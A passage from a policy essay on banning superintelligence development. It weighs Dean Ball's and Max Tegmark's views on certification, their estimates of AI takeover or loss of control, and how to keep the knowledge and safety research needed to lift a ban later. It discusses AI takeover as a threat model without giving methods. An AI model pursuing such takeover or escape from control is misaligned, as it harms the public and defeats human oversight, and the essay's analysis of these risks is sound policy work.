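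Ball replied that regulators rarely ask anyone to prove a negative. Aviation authorities check that a plane's turbine blades and other parts meet standards engineers developed through long experience, rather than demanding proof that it will never crash. Nobody has comparable standards for a system that can do almost anything. He also argued that researchers can't establish whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Under a ban, only an approved group could do that, which would give it a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world.

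His other objections are about how a ban could wrongly stay in place. Workers and companies threatened by AI could use an approval process to block systems that were harmless but disruptive. Regulators also build the assumptions of their time into their rules. Ball gives the example of the American drug regulator, whose trials measure average effects in large groups and are therefore poorly suited to treatments tailored to one patient. A rule written in the 2020s for lifting a ban could become outdated in the same way.

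Ball and Tegmark disagreed less than the motion suggested. Ball said he wouldn't worry much about the outcome if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, though he would not support such a law. He feared a committee that asked whether a model might eliminate jobs. Tegmark agreed that this was a real danger, and said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the government. Legislators could therefore have certifiers answer only the question about control, and leave questions about jobs, faith and fairness to voters.

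They still disagreed widely about the danger. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 percent without anything like drug approval, and Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that killed large numbers of people at about 0.01 percent. In the example above, where a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, a 90 percent danger would make the irrevocable ban better if successors approved more than about 1 percent of unsafe systems. At 0.01 percent, there would be no reason to wait. But Tegmark's estimate was for a race without safety standards, so it need not hold permanently. He said that we would be much better off building superintelligence safely in 20 years than racing to build it in three, which is an argument for a ban that people can lift.

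### What people must keep in order to decide

A right to repeal a ban is of little use to people who can no longer judge whether to repeal it. In the 2000s the United States set out to refurbish a nuclear warhead and found that it no longer knew how to make one of the materials, code-named Fogbank. It had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who had worked on it in the 1980s had retired or left. Relearning the process took years, even though the program was well funded and the loss was unintended. A government that discouraged a whole field of research would lose far more knowledge.

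A ban should first protect safety research, which needs AI systems to study. The limit in MIRI's draft is a little below the computation used for some well-known models of 2025, so researchers could keep studying systems of roughly that kind. They would learn less about much stronger systems, and this is where Ball's objection is strongest. Governments could allow experiments on stronger systems in a few guarded laboratories. Rival countries could run these laboratories jointly and publish what they learned about safety, to prevent the monopoly Ball fears.

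Later generations will also need records of what the drafters feared, which tests they relied on, why they set each limit where they did, and which attempts at control had failed. Without these, a commission in 2126 could not tell whether the original reasons still held. It would also need members with regular practice in testing AI systems, and critics who could argue for repeal without risking their jobs or their freedom.

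All this makes the ban easier to break. Research into how a system works inside may show how to build a better one, and the people best able to certify a superintelligence are also best able to make one in secret. Governments face the same problem with smallpox. Since its eradication in 1980, they have kept the virus in two guarded laboratories, one American and one Russian, and have repeatedly put off destroying it, partly so that scientists can develop vaccines and treatments. Keeping the virus is risky. In 1978 it apparently escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a woman who worked upstairs.

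Destroying the knowledge would make secret construction harder, but it would not reliably prevent wrongful repeal. Successors who knew less would be worse at recognizing an unsafe system, so if they could still lift the ban, their *e* would rise. For now, governments can preserve much of the research at acceptable risk, because a thief who stole it would still need thousands of chips. If training becomes cheaper, the same archive will become more dangerous each year, and its keepers may have to restrict access to the methods most useful for building superintelligence while keeping the safety evidence public.
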